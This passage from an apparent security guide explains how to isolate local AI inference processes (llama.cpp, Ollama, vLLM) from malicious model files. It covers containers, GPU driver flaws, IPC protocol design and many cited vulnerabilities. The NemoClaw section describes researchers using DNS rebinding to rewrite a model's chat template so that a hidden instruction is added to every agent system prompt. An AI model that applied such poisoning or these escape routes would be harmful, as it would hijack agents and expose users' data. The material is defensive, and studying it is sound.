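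A virtual machine runs a complete operating system on simulated hardware, and the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the rest of the computer's. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside is still confined unless they can also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, or in one of its simulated devices. The second operating system needs its own block of memory and takes time to start. Two virtual machines also can't easily share one copy of a model's weights.

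Chromium's design principles warn that virtual machines don't provide security by themselves. If a virtual machine mounts the user's documents as a shared folder, a malicious model inside it can delete them without attacking the hypervisor.

### WebAssembly inside a process

WebAssembly, an instruction format for modules that run inside another program, isolates code at a smaller scale. A developer can compile a C++ parser into a module that has its own block of memory and can't address anything outside it. The module can call only the functions that the surrounding program gives it. If a false length makes the parser write past the end of a buffer, the write can corrupt only the module's own memory.

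This would suit a preview that shows a model's name and size, because starting a process for each file in a folder is slow. It suits inference less well. The original format uses 32-bit addresses, which limits a module to 4 GiB and leaves little memory for computation after loading a 3.5 GB model. A 64-bit version removes the limit, but the module then usually needs extra checks on its memory accesses, which slow it down.

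The boundary also depends on the software that translates the module into processor instructions. A bug in that software can let an attacker run code in the surrounding process, so a cautious developer would still restrict that process. The application shouldn't trust the module's output, because an attacker who has corrupted the module's memory can make it return any name or size.

### Common mistakes with containers

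Most people who follow llama.cpp's advice to isolate untrusted models will use a container, but they can easily start one that protects very little.

Programs in a container often run as root, the superuser. Unless the container engine uses a user namespace, this is the same account as root on the host, with some capabilities removed. An attacker who escapes the container can then act as root on the host, and one who only reaches a shared folder can act as root on the files in it. The model process needs none of these rights and should run under an ordinary account.

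Model files are usually in the user's home folder, so the shortest command that works shares the whole folder with the container. This gives an attacker who compromises the model process access to the documents and keys that the container was supposed to protect. It is safer to share only the model file, with read-only access.

Some management tools request access to the Unix socket through which Docker receives commands. Anyone who can use this socket can normally start a container with the entire disk mounted, which effectively gives them control of the machine. Sharing the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because a process can still connect to it and send commands. *systemd.exec(5)* describes the same limitation for read-only folders.

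Containers can normally make outgoing connections, and many model runners use them to download models. A malicious model can use the same access to send out every prompt it receives. It can also reach other devices on the home network, including some that have no password because their owner assumed only the family could connect. To prevent this, the user can download the model in one container and load it in another that has no network access. The second container can still take requests through a Unix socket in a folder shared only with the application.

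## Giving the model process a GPU or neural accelerator

The CPU-only model process needs just memory, threads, one file and one socket. A process that uses a GPU also needs access to the graphics driver, which is very large and runs partly in the kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel part can switch off the sandbox and open the user's notes.

NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) promotes the company's OpenShell sandbox by pointing out that its file, network and system call rules all stay active when a user adds a GPU. This is useful, but the rules don't cover what the driver does with a request it accepts.

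The driver also complicates start-up, because it loads libraries and opens files that the sandbox would block. Chromium's (2023) code for starting its own model process connects to each suitable GPU and then disconnects, to load the driver's libraries before the sandbox takes effect. On Linux, the process then gets extra rules for its brand of GPU and a helper that opens a fixed list of files. A GPU sandbox is therefore less restrictive from the start than a CPU-only one.

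### From the inference library to the device

Suppose llama.cpp has to multiply a tensor of weights by the data for the current token. The request passes through five stages.

| Stage | Normal use | What a hijacked model process can send |
|---|---|---|
| Inference library | Picks a small GPU program and gives it the tensors' addresses and sizes | Any program, addresses and sizes |
| User-mode driver | Compiles the program and translates the request into the device's own commands | Anything, because this driver is a library in the same process |
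| System call | Asks the kernel driver for GPU memory or a command queue | Any command that the sandbox allows, with any details |
| Kernel driver | Checks the details, reserves memory and sets which memory the GPU can access | Requests designed to exploit a mistake in those checks |
| Device | Runs the commands in the queue | Any GPU program, within the memory that the kernel driver has assigned |

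The system call is usually `ioctl`, which sends a command to an open device file. Its arguments include a command number and the address of memory holding the details. A seccomp filter can read only the number and the address, so it can block whole driver features but can't detect a false length inside a permitted request. Landlock's rule for device commands doesn't help if the program opened the device before restricting itself.

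On many systems, the process can add commands to its queue without making a system call each time. The GPU then reads and writes memory by itself. The kernel driver sets up page tables that list the memory available to each process, and only these tables prevent the GPU from accessing other programs' data.

### Models that reach the driver without a takeover

An attacker can also use a model file to reach a flawed driver without exploiting a bug in the inference library. The file determines which operations the library runs and how large the tensors are, and an unusual combination might trigger a driver bug. The attacker has much less control this way, because the library still sends only the kinds of request that its developers wrote. However, neither a perfect GGUF parser nor a filter for unusual driver calls would stop the attack.

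GCVE's *CVE-2025-0932* (2025) describes a comparable flaw in the user-mode driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. Valid operations could give a program access to memory that the driver had already released. Web pages could trigger it through WebGL and WebGPU, the browser interfaces for graphics, so an attacker didn't have to hijack the browser first. The record doesn't mention models.

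Neural accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic in neural networks, make this route more direct. Many of them need a compiler to translate the whole model into a program for the chip, so the compiler must interpret layers and sizes that the attacker chose. TensorRT compiles models this way for NVIDIA's GPUs. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced a security fix for TensorRT in version 10.16.1.

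The risk from a compiler flaw depends on where the compiler runs. If it is a library inside the model process, a flaw gives the attacker control only of a process that the design already treats as hostile. If a system service or the kernel driver does some of the compiling, the same flaw can let the attacker escape the sandbox. The developer should check where compilation happens for each accelerator before enabling it. This concern comes from how accelerators work, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about GPU drivers.

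### Recent flaws in GPU kernel drivers

NVIDIA disclosed a set of driver flaws on 18 May 2026. ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* lists 13 in the display driver, eight of them rated high. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14, but its total also covers NVIDIA's virtual GPU and cloud gaming software. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, is a use-after-free rated 8.8 out of 10.

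Another flaw from that set closely matches the case of a hijacked model process. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), the kernel part of the driver failed to check whether a user was allowed to access certain GPU resources. An attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could use the flaw to run code or gain further rights, without any action by the user. It affected GeForce cards, the kind used in home computers, on Windows and Linux. NVIDIA fixed it in version 596.36 for Windows and 595.71.05 for Linux, with separate fixes for older driver series. CISA knew of no exploitation. A strict filter might have blocked the attack, but the flawed driver call isn't identified in the record.

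The next large set, which NVIDIA disclosed on 30 September 2026, contained 114 flaws, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The display driver accounted for 98 of them, 63 rated high and 35 medium, including some in its kernel component and firmware. They include familiar mistakes, such as integer overflows and writes outside allocated memory. The increase from 13 to 98 is probably due more to closer scrutiny than to a sudden decline in code quality, but it suggests that many flaws had still not been found.

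Arm's Mali drivers have a worse record because attackers have exploited their flaws. SecurityWeek names two of these, CVE-2022-22706 and CVE-2023-4211, and notes that commercial spyware vendors have exploited some Mali flaws. GitHub Security Lab explains a newer flaw, CVE-2025-0072, which Arm disclosed in May 2025. The kernel driver gave a process direct access to some driver-managed memory, and the process could still reach that memory after the driver had released it.

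Arm disclosed several more flaws in the Mali kernel driver on 8 September 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0001* (2026), a copy of Arm's record, describes a flaw in which valid GPU operations are again enough to reach freed memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0860* (2026) describes a leak of sensitive kernel information, which could help an attacker exploit another flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5729* (2026) covers a related use-after-free and lists driver version r56p0 as unaffected.

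Sandboxing doesn't replace driver updates. In May, OSG (2026), a research-computing organization, advised administrators to start with the machines that run untrusted work or have several users. A home computer that loads strangers' models belongs in the same group. Laptop owners may get the update from the computer's maker. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026) dates its fix for one Alienware model to 14 May, four days before NVIDIA's announcement, but other models and makers can take longer.

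### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit escape

Giving a container access to a GPU can let a process escape the container even when the driver has no flaws. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects each container to the host's driver by running a helper program as root on the host when the container starts.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0. The helper inherited environment variables from the container image, the package of files and settings the container starts from. A malicious image could use these variables to make the helper load the attacker's code, which then ran as root outside the container. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and NVIDIA published its notice on 15 July.

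Toolkit version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for managing clusters, as affected, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as fixed. Anyone running that version should check which toolkit version it installs.

A malicious GGUF file can't use this flaw by itself, because the helper runs before anything reads the model. The flaw endangers people who download a ready-made container image with a model and an inference program inside. The toolkit had an earlier container escape, CVE-2024-0132, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Wiz found a way around its fix. That bypass is tracked as CVE-2025-23359. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

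### Data left in GPU memory

The kernel clears main memory before giving it to another process, but some GPUs didn't clear their local memory, a small, fast region that GPU programs use for intermediate results. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) showed that a program on these GPUs could read what another program had left there. The attacker only needed to be able to run GPU programs, and could be in a different container or account.

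The researchers tested this on llama.cpp with an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. Each read returned about 5.5 MB, or about 181 MB over one question to a seven-billion-weight model. They could recognize a public model from fragments of its weights. They then captured the data entering its last layer, about 4 KB per token, and used their own copy of the model to compute the answer from it. They had replaced llama.cpp's multiplication code with a more conventional version to keep the demonstration simple, so the result doesn't show exactly what unmodified llama.cpp would have leaked.

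This kind of leak undermines the rule of one process per client. A hijacked model process can't read another process's main memory, but on an affected GPU it could collect pieces of that process's conversations.

Trail of Bits observed the leak on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their devices weren't affected. The makers' responses varied:

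- **Apple** confirmed fixes in its M3 and A17 chips. In January 2024, a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked.
- **Qualcomm** released a firmware patch for some devices.
- **Imagination** released a fix in December 2023.
- **AMD** created a mode that stops processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them.

AMD's mode is off by default and can slow the GPU down, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*. AMD began releasing it in May 2024. The Windows driver for the RX 7000 and 9000 series got it in June 2025, and AMD was then aiming to add it for many older cards in October 2025. Even with every update installed, a Radeon owner is therefore unprotected unless an administrator has turned the mode on.

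### Five ways to limit the exposure

| Remedy | What an attacker can still reach | Hardware | Ordinary laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown models run on the CPU only | The few system calls that the sandbox allows | Any | Yes |
| A separate GPU process checks commands | The driver, through permitted commands | Most GPUs | Yes, if the inference engine supports it |
| gVisor filters driver calls | The driver, through permitted calls | Certain NVIDIA GPUs on Linux | Rarely |
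| A virtual machine gets a virtual GPU | The software that divides up the GPU | Mostly servers and workstations | Rarely |
| A virtual machine gets the whole GPU | The GPU and its firmware | A GPU that nothing else uses | Rarely |

**Running the model only on the CPU** removes the driver from the attacker's reach, provided that the sandbox also hides the device files, but it slows generation. The processor has to read all the weights to produce each token, so a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 70 GB per second can get at most 70 / 3.5 = 20 tokens per second from a 3.5 GB model. A graphics card with 350 GB per second could reach 100. The gap is smaller on the many laptops whose GPU shares the main memory, since both processors have the same bandwidth limit, though the GPU still helps with long prompts.

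The application also needs a rule for when a model may move to the GPU. It is better to base this rule on who published the model than on a week without crashes on the CPU, because a malicious file can do nothing harmful until it detects a GPU.

The model process can send its requests to a separate GPU process, which checks them and is the only process that can open the device. Browsers do this for web pages that use WebGPU. Trail of Bits found that LeftoverLocals didn't affect browser interfaces such as WebGPU, because they add memory checks to each GPU program. But checks can't stop every attack, since web pages could trigger the Mali flaw using only valid operations. The checks also have to run outside the model process, so that an attacker who hijacks that process can't skip them.

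gVisor normally handles a container's system calls itself, but it can't replace a GPU driver. According to *GPU Support*, gVisor forwards driver calls to the real NVIDIA driver and blocks every command that isn't on its list. It exposes only three kinds of device file and, by default, leaves out the graphics and video functions. gVisor still protects the rest of the kernel, with little loss of speed.

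An attacker can still exploit a flaw in a permitted command. gVisor doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes directly. gVisor's original design, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly excluded any isolation of GPU work beyond what the driver and hardware already provide.

gVisor officially supports data-centre GPUs such as the T4 and H100. Consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 will probably work without official support. gVisor also has to match the driver version exactly, because NVIDIA can change the format of its commands in any release. After a security update like September's, a user may have to wait until gVisor supports the new driver, or run the new driver without the filter.

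**Virtual GPUs.** NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one card. Each virtual machine has its own driver, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that driver gains control of only that machine's kernel. The manager on the host that divides up the card becomes the new target. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a memory overflow that a malicious virtual machine could trigger in the manager. The September 2026 set included 16 vGPU flaws, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that one in the Linux manager, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9.

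Windows offers a simpler way to share a GPU on ordinary laptops, for example with Linux programs running in its built-in virtual machine. It forwards their GPU requests to the host's driver, so a flaw in that driver is still a risk.

The host can give the whole GPU to a virtual machine, so that only the virtual machine's driver controls it. An attacker who exploits that driver is still inside the virtual machine. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory the GPU can access, so the attacker can't simply use the GPU to overwrite the host's memory. The remaining risk is the device itself, including any altered firmware that an attacker might leave on it for the next user.

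Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* shows that giving a sandbox access to a GPU is still far from everyday use. The feature is experimental and works only with NVIDIA GPUs on x86-64 Linux computers. The user must turn on the IOMMU, and must also rebuild a bundle of driver files after each Docker Sandboxes upgrade. The feature needs a GPU that nothing else is using, which rules out a laptop whose only GPU runs the display.

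For the note-taking application, loading unknown models only on the CPU is the most practical choice. It needs no special hardware, and users can probably wait a few extra seconds for a short summary of a note.

### Parsing on the CPU and computing on the GPU

A developer could also split the model process in two. One process, without GPU access, would parse the file and send the tensors to the second, which would run the calculations on the GPU. The second process would still receive numbers that the attacker chose, so the benefit depends on what else it accepts.

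The weights are the least dangerous part of the model, because multiplying two tensors takes the same steps and touches the same memory even if their values are malicious. Tensor sizes are more dangerous because they determine how much memory the GPU process reserves and how far it reads. Some operations also use calculated values as positions in memory, so the GPU process has to check that each position falls inside the tensor. For example, some models score several groups of weights and then use only the highest-scoring groups.

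Separating the parser from the GPU process adds little protection if the GPU process accepts any GPU program the parser sends. An attacker who takes over the parser can no longer call the driver directly, but can still send a program designed to exploit it.

The gain is much larger if the GPU process has its own fixed set of GPU programs and accepts only short descriptions of operations, such as "multiply tensor 12 by tensor 40". The GPU process can then compare every size with the length of the data before it contacts the driver. An attacker who exploits a false length in the GGUF metadata gains control of only the parser, which can't reach the driver. To get further, they need a second flaw, either in the code that reads these descriptions or in how the driver handles an ordinary multiplication.

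The parser can put the weights in shared memory instead of sending them through a socket. But the GPU process should copy each description out of shared memory before checking it, or a hijacked parser could change a size after it is checked and before it is used. The parser should also send the whole list of operations once, when the model loads, because sending a separate message for every operation would slow down the generation of each token.

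The GPU process needs the same file and network restrictions as any other model process, since the attacker may take it over too. Building separate processes for parsing and computation is a lot of work if the inference engine is designed to do both in one. The work makes sense for an engine's developers, who can do it once for every application that uses the engine.

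## Messages between the model process and the rest of the application

A model process without access to files, the network or a GPU still has its socket to the broker. An attacker who takes over the process can send any bytes through that socket. The broker can't run under the same restrictions, because it must open model files and start programs. If a false length in a reply makes the broker write past the end of a buffer, the attacker gains the broker's rights without needing a flaw in the kernel or the graphics driver.

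The code that reads these replies is therefore as exposed to attack as a GGUF parser, and a mistake in it would do more harm. But it can be much shorter, because the application's developer chooses the message format.

### A minimal protocol

The note-taking application needs only five kinds of message. Each starts with a 12-byte header of three numbers: the message type, the request number and the length of the contents.

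| Message | Sender | Contents | Largest contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Broker | None, but the model's file descriptor comes with it | 0 bytes |
| Generate | Broker | Maximum number of tokens, then the text | 1 MiB |
| Cancel | Broker | None | 0 bytes |
| Token | Model process | The text of one token | 1,024 bytes |
| Error | Model process | A code from a fixed list, where 0 means success | 4 bytes |

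The model process ends every load or generate request with exactly one error message, so the broker can detect when it has finished. It also sends an error message with request number 0 after locking itself down, to signal that it is ready for the model.

The developer should follow a few rules in this protocol and in any extension of it.

| Rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Accept a fixed list of types, each only when it makes sense | The attacker reaches a function meant for start-up or testing |
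| Check the length before reserving memory | A false length corrupts or exhausts the receiver's memory |
| Send numbers and text, never serialized objects | Reading the message runs the attacker's code |
| Refer to objects by number, never by memory address | The attacker reads or changes the receiver's memory |
| Never send file paths | The receiver opens a file that the sender couldn't |
| Match every reply to an open request | The end of a cancelled summary appears in the next one |
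| Set time limits, and never wait for just one process | A silent model process freezes the application |

The receiver needs a minimum and a maximum for every number in a message, because a message within the length limit can still contain a bad number. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a flaw in llama-server, which accepted a setting from web requests without checking whether it was negative. A negative value could make the server write outside its memory once the conversation filled the space available to the model.

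File paths have caused trouble in Ollama. Sen and colleagues list a flaw in which a client gave `/dev/random` as a model's path, and the server never finished reading it because this special file supplies endless random bytes. In two other flaws, Ollama's error messages revealed whether particular files existed. Sending an error code instead of a text message can't leak such details, and it prevents a hijacked model process from writing its own error text, such as a request for the user's password.

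### A malformed reply

Suppose the user asks for a summary of at most 500 tokens, and the broker numbers this request 7. A malicious model has taken over the model process, which replies with a token message for request 7 whose stated length is 4,294,967,295 (2^32 − 1) bytes.

A careless broker might add one byte for the zero that marks the end of a string in C. The result is 2^32, which doesn't fit in a 32-bit number and becomes 0. The broker would then reserve almost no memory and copy in whatever the attacker sent. A careful broker does this instead:

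1. It reads exactly 12 bytes into a block of fixed size.
2. It checks the type. The model process may send only token and error messages, so this one passes.
3. It checks that request 7 is open and asked for text, which is also true.
4. It compares the length with the limit of 1,024 bytes for a token, and the message fails.

At this point the broker has neither reserved memory for the contents nor read any of them. It kills the model process and reports the failure to the user interface. The broker cannot safely skip the bad message and continue, because it can no longer tell where the next message starts. OpenSSH's monitor also shuts down after an invalid request.

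If the stated length had been 900, the broker would have waited up to a few seconds for the rest of the message, then checked that the contents were valid text. Some models split one character across two tokens, so the model process has to hold back the first part until the second arrives. The broker also counts the tokens and stops at 500, which limits the whole reply to 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 bytes.

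The time limit works only if the broker can do other things while it waits. This applies to sending as well as receiving, because a hijacked process can stop reading from its socket, and a broker that waits to finish sending its message will then hang.

Request numbers catch accidental errors such as a late token, but they don't isolate clients from each other. If two clients share a model process, an attacker who controls that process can label one client's text with the other's request number. Giving each client its own model process and socket prevents this.

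A message can pass every check and still contain harmful text, so the user interface should display messages as plain text, particularly if the interface is built from web pages. According to Sen and colleagues, LocalAI's web interface didn't do this with model names, so a script in a name could run in the browser of anyone who viewed it. Text that an agent turns into commands needs further checks that the broker can't make.

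### vLLM's pickled messages

vLLM can spread a large model over several processes, and its seven pickle flaws were in the channels between them. These channels used ZeroMQ (a messaging library), buffers in shared memory, and TCPStore, a PyTorch service through which processes share values. In six of the flaws, vLLM used pickle directly. In the seventh, TCPStore used it internally, so a developer searching vLLM's own code for pickle would not have found it. Sen and colleagues consider this a weakness of the whole architecture, not seven separate bugs.

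Developers probably choose pickle for such channels because they control the code at both ends and expect that no outsider can send anything. This assumption failed in vLLM partly because a separate flaw made an internal service accept connections from other machines regardless of the administrator's settings. In a divided application, the assumption fails as soon as a malicious model takes over one end. The attacker could then take control of the broker by sending it a pickled summary.

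This mistake is easy to make in Python because the standard `multiprocessing` module pickles everything that a program puts in one of its queues or passes to a connection's `send` method. The `send_bytes` and `recv_bytes` methods transfer plain bytes and are safe to use with a protocol like the one above. JSON is also much safer than pickle, as long as the receiver doesn't look up functions by names taken from the message. Keras did this with names in its model files.

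### Memory addresses in llama.cpp's RPC server

A developer who wants to separate the parser from the GPU process might consider llama.cpp's remote procedure call (RPC) server, which lets llama.cpp spread a model over several machines. In a remote procedure call, one process calls a function that runs in another. Rohlf (2025) explains in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* that ggml arranges a model's tensors in a graph whose nodes mostly contain operations such as multiplication. A client sends this graph to the server, which computes it.

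The client first asks the server to reserve a block of memory and can then ask for the block's address. When the client later describes a tensor, it includes an address for the tensor's data, and the server has to check that this address lies inside the block. If the server skips the check, the client can read or change other parts of the server's memory. Sen and colleagues count three flaws in this server and trace them to its lack of a password and its use of raw memory addresses.

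NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes one way the check failed. The message has a field that identifies the memory block, and the server skipped all its range checks if this field was 0. An attacker could use this to run code. Random placement of code in memory gave no protection, because the server sends clients its memory addresses during normal operation. The developers fixed the flaw in build b8492.

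A similar flaw, CVE-2026-137567, appeared nearly 3,000 builds later. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the description in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658 as affected. A client could make the server write outside the reserved block by naming a tensor with no elements as the destination of a copy. Faisal explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) that the server skipped its range check for such a tensor. An attacker could crash the server or run code on it without a password.

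VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November 2026, two days after the developers released the fix. ThreatRoundup rates its severity 9.3 and Faisal rates it 9.8, probably because they use different versions of the scoring system. ThreatRoundup found no public exploit code. The RPC server is an optional part of llama.cpp, so most people who run a model on one computer aren't exposed.

In both flaws, one special value got past a check that otherwise worked. A protocol without addresses doesn't need that check. The GPU process would keep its own table of tensors, and a message would refer to "tensor 12, from byte 4,096". The GPU process would then look up the address and size itself, and a false tensor number would match nothing in the table. It would still have to check the position and length, in an order that can't overflow:

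position ≤ size, and then length ≤ size − position.

The RPC server has also had simpler flaws that let malformed messages stop it. llama.cpp's *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling* describes several such messages, including one that gave a number type that doesn't exist. The developers made the server reject these messages and keep running. According to GitLink's copy of the change, the server also began comparing the number of tensors a client claims to send with the message's actual size. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes a later flaw of the same kind, in which false tensor dimensions can stop the server. The project's issue tracker automatically closed the report because nobody had responded.

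A crash like this is tolerable in a GPU process that the broker can restart, but the same crash in the broker would close the application and perhaps lose an unsaved note.

### Shared memory

Text is small enough to send over a socket. Even if the model process sent a 4-byte probability for each of 128,000 possible tokens, it would send 512,000 bytes per step, or about 26 MB per second at 50 tokens per second, and a socket can carry far more than that. But if a parser sends 3.5 GB of weights to a GPU process over one, the kernel has to copy them twice, once from the sender and once to the receiver. Shared memory avoids both copies by giving the two processes access to the same block of memory.

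The disadvantage is that the sender can change the data while the receiver is using it. Suppose the GPU process has a 4 MB buffer, and a hijacked parser has put a tensor and its size in shared memory:

1. The GPU process reads the size, 4 MB, and finds that the tensor fits.
2. The parser changes the size to 400 MB.
3. The GPU process reads the size again to find out how much to copy, and writes far past the end of its buffer.

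This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Ordinary tests rarely find it because the gap between steps 1 and 3 may last less than a microsecond, but an attacker can keep switching the value back and forth from another processor core until a switch lands in that gap.

The receiver should therefore copy the size before checking it, and use only the copy. In C and C++, even code that reads a value once can be unsafe, because the compiler assumes that nothing else changes ordinary memory and may produce a program that reads the value twice. The developer has to mark these reads as volatile or atomic to stop the compiler from repeating them.

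Copying the weights would lose the benefit of sharing them. The receiver can leave them in shared memory as long as it uses them only for arithmetic, but it has to copy any values used as indices into another tensor before checking them.

Opening the shared memory as read-only in the receiver doesn't stop the sender from writing to it. On Linux, the sender can finish writing and then seal the memory against changes. The receiver has to confirm the seals itself before it uses the data. The seals should also cover the size, because otherwise the sender could shrink the memory and the receiver would crash when it tried to read the missing part.

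Processes often use shared memory as a ring buffer, where the sender adds messages at one position and the receiver removes them at another. Both positions are usually stored in the shared memory too. The receiver should keep its own position privately and check the sender's position every time it reads it, or a false position could make it read outside the buffer.

### Local web servers

Many developers avoid designing a protocol by running the model in a local web server, such as llama-server or Ollama. The server normally listens on localhost (127.0.0.1), which other computers can't reach. However, any program on the same computer can connect, whichever account it runs under, and the connection's source address doesn't identify the program. These programs include the browser, which runs code from the websites the user visits.

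Under the same-origin policy, browsers let a web page freely read replies only from the site it came from, which they identify mainly by name and port. DNS rebinding gets around this rule. DNS translates names into addresses, and the owner of a name chooses the address. An attacker's name first leads to the attacker's own server, which delivers the page. The attacker then changes the address to 127.0.0.1. The name hasn't changed, so the browser lets the page send requests to a server on the user's computer and read the replies.

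*Technical Advisory* (Doussot, April 2024) showed that a web page could use this attack on Ollama to steal data from files on the user's computer. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.29. A server can detect rebinding from the request's Host header, which contains the hostname the browser requested. During an attack, that is the attacker's hostname instead of `localhost`.

### The NemoClaw case

Changing one network setting can turn this protection off. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the AI agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox and can use Ollama on the same computer to run the model. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) explains that the sandbox runs in a Docker container, from which the agent can't reach the computer's localhost address. NemoClaw therefore made Ollama listen on every network interface. Ollama skips its Host check whenever it listens on anything other than localhost, and its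 other check, on where a request comes from, doesn't stop DNS rebinding.

The researchers' web page could then use all of Ollama's functions without a password, including the one that creates and overwrites models. They changed the model's chat template so that it added a hidden instruction to every system prompt. Adding a system prompt to the model wouldn't have worked, because the agent's own system prompt replaces it. The altered template persisted in later conversations, and the agent's replies included the researchers' marker. Other devices on the same network could reach Ollama directly, although NemoClaw's installation message said it was using Ollama on localhost.

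The attack left the agent's sandbox intact because it targeted the unprotected server behind it. The minimal protocol would have limited the damage, since it has no message for changing a model. An attacker who gained control of that channel could run and cancel prompts, but the next user's model would be unchanged.

The flaw's CVE number is CVE-2026-65105. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026), a copy of the official record, shows that NVIDIA reserved the number on 21 July and published the record on the evening of 25 August. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) had already used the number that morning. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) incorrectly reported that nobody had assigned one by 25 August.

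The flaw has a score of 8.1 out of 10 in the record, but that score is for an attacker on the same local network and includes no harm to data integrity. It therefore seems to cover direct access to Ollama but not the altered template, which the researchers consider the most serious result.

The affected versions are less certain. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected but also links the fix to 0.0.25. Network Security Magazine lists 0.0.34 as affected on Windows and 0.0.35 as the fix for macOS and Linux. Checking how Ollama is listening is therefore safer than relying on a version number.

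NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* describes a safer arrangement. Ollama listens only on localhost, and containers connect to a second program that forwards a request to Ollama only if it includes a secret token. A web page can't get requests through this program because it doesn't have the token. But when Ollama runs directly on Windows, NemoClaw still makes it listen on every interface. According to Itach and Luz's account of Ollama, listening on every interface also turns off the Host check.

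A token should be long and random, because a password chosen by a person generally offers little protection if a local server allows unlimited guesses. Digital IT News' *Oasis Security Uncovers Critical OpenClaw Vulnerability* reports an earlier flaw in OpenClaw itself that let a malicious website take over an agent, even though the agent listened only on localhost and required a password.

### Unix sockets and named pipes

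Unix sockets and Windows named pipes avoid most of these problems. Web pages can't open either, and the receiver can get the caller's identity from the operating system.

| Channel | Who can connect | What the receiver can learn about the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on localhost | Any program on the computer, and web pages through the browser | Nothing reliable without a token |
| Unix socket with a path | Accounts with permission to use the socket's file | Account and process number |
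| Windows named pipe | Accounts on the pipe's access list | Account and process number |
| Unnamed pair of sockets | Only processes that receive one of the two ends | The broker already knows |

For the note-taking application, the unnamed socket pair is the best choice. The broker creates both sockets, keeps one and passes the other to the model process at startup. No other program can connect, because the channel has no name or address. The developer can also block the model process's network access completely. A model process that runs a web server on localhost usually needs some network access, which an attacker could use to contact other local servers.

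The sockets can carry file descriptors in both directions, so a hijacked model process could send the broker thousands of them until the broker can't open any more files. The broker should read messages so that the kernel discards any attached descriptors.

A daemon needs a named channel because its clients start separately. On Linux, it can get the account that opened each connection from the kernel, so the client can't forge it, and then send the request to that account's own model process. The process number is less useful because the system may reuse it after the program exits. Neither identifier separates two programs running under the same account, so the daemon can't distinguish a malicious program that the user has installed from the notes program.

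On Windows, other computers may be able to connect to a named pipe unless the developer refuses remote clients. Another program can also create a pipe with the expected name first and receive requests meant for the daemon. The daemon should therefore create its pipe with a setting that makes creation fail if the name already exists, and the client should check which process is at the other end before it sends a private note.

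## Protecting the components that write files and run commands

A broker that checks every message can still do harm if it carries out a well-formed request that the sender had no right to make. Security researchers call a privileged program tricked this way a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and users could tell it where to save debugging output. One user named a billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

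The compiler had no memory error, and the user didn't have to take control of it. In a local AI application, the broker, the writer, the updater and any daemon can become confused deputies. A sandbox around the model process doesn't protect them, because they need the rights it removes.

### A digest that became a file path

When Ollama downloads a model, the registry first sends a manifest, which lists the model's parts and gives the SHA-256 hash, or digest, that Ollama uses to name each one. A valid digest has 64 hexadecimal digits, but Ollama didn't check this format before version 0.1.34, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024).

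Wiz's *Probllama* describes how a false digest could make the Ollama server save an attacker's data in any folder on the disk. Two dots in a file path mean "the folder above", so a digest with enough of them could lead out of the model store. Ollama uses its own registry by default, but a request can name another one, and anyone can set one up.

The researchers also used the mistake to read files. They gave the server a manifest whose digest was the path of an existing file. When they asked the server to upload that model to their registry, it sent them the file. In Ollama's Docker version, the server ran as root and accepted connections from the network. The researchers overwrote a system setting there so that every new program loaded a library they had written, which gave them control of the container.

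The server wrote the file during the download, so a sandbox around the loader would not have helped. Restricting the server to its model folder would have limited the damage, though an attacker could still have replaced other models there.

Ollama's developers had a fix about four hours after Wiz reported the flaw in May 2024, and released it three days later. Sen and colleagues describe two similar mistakes elsewhere in Ollama's import code. One involved the names of files inside ZIP archives, and in the other, a registry's login request made Ollama send its credentials to the attacker's server. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that can crash the download code. The organization reported it in May 2025 and published it in July 2026, with no remedy except restricting access to Ollama.

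### Writing a file safely

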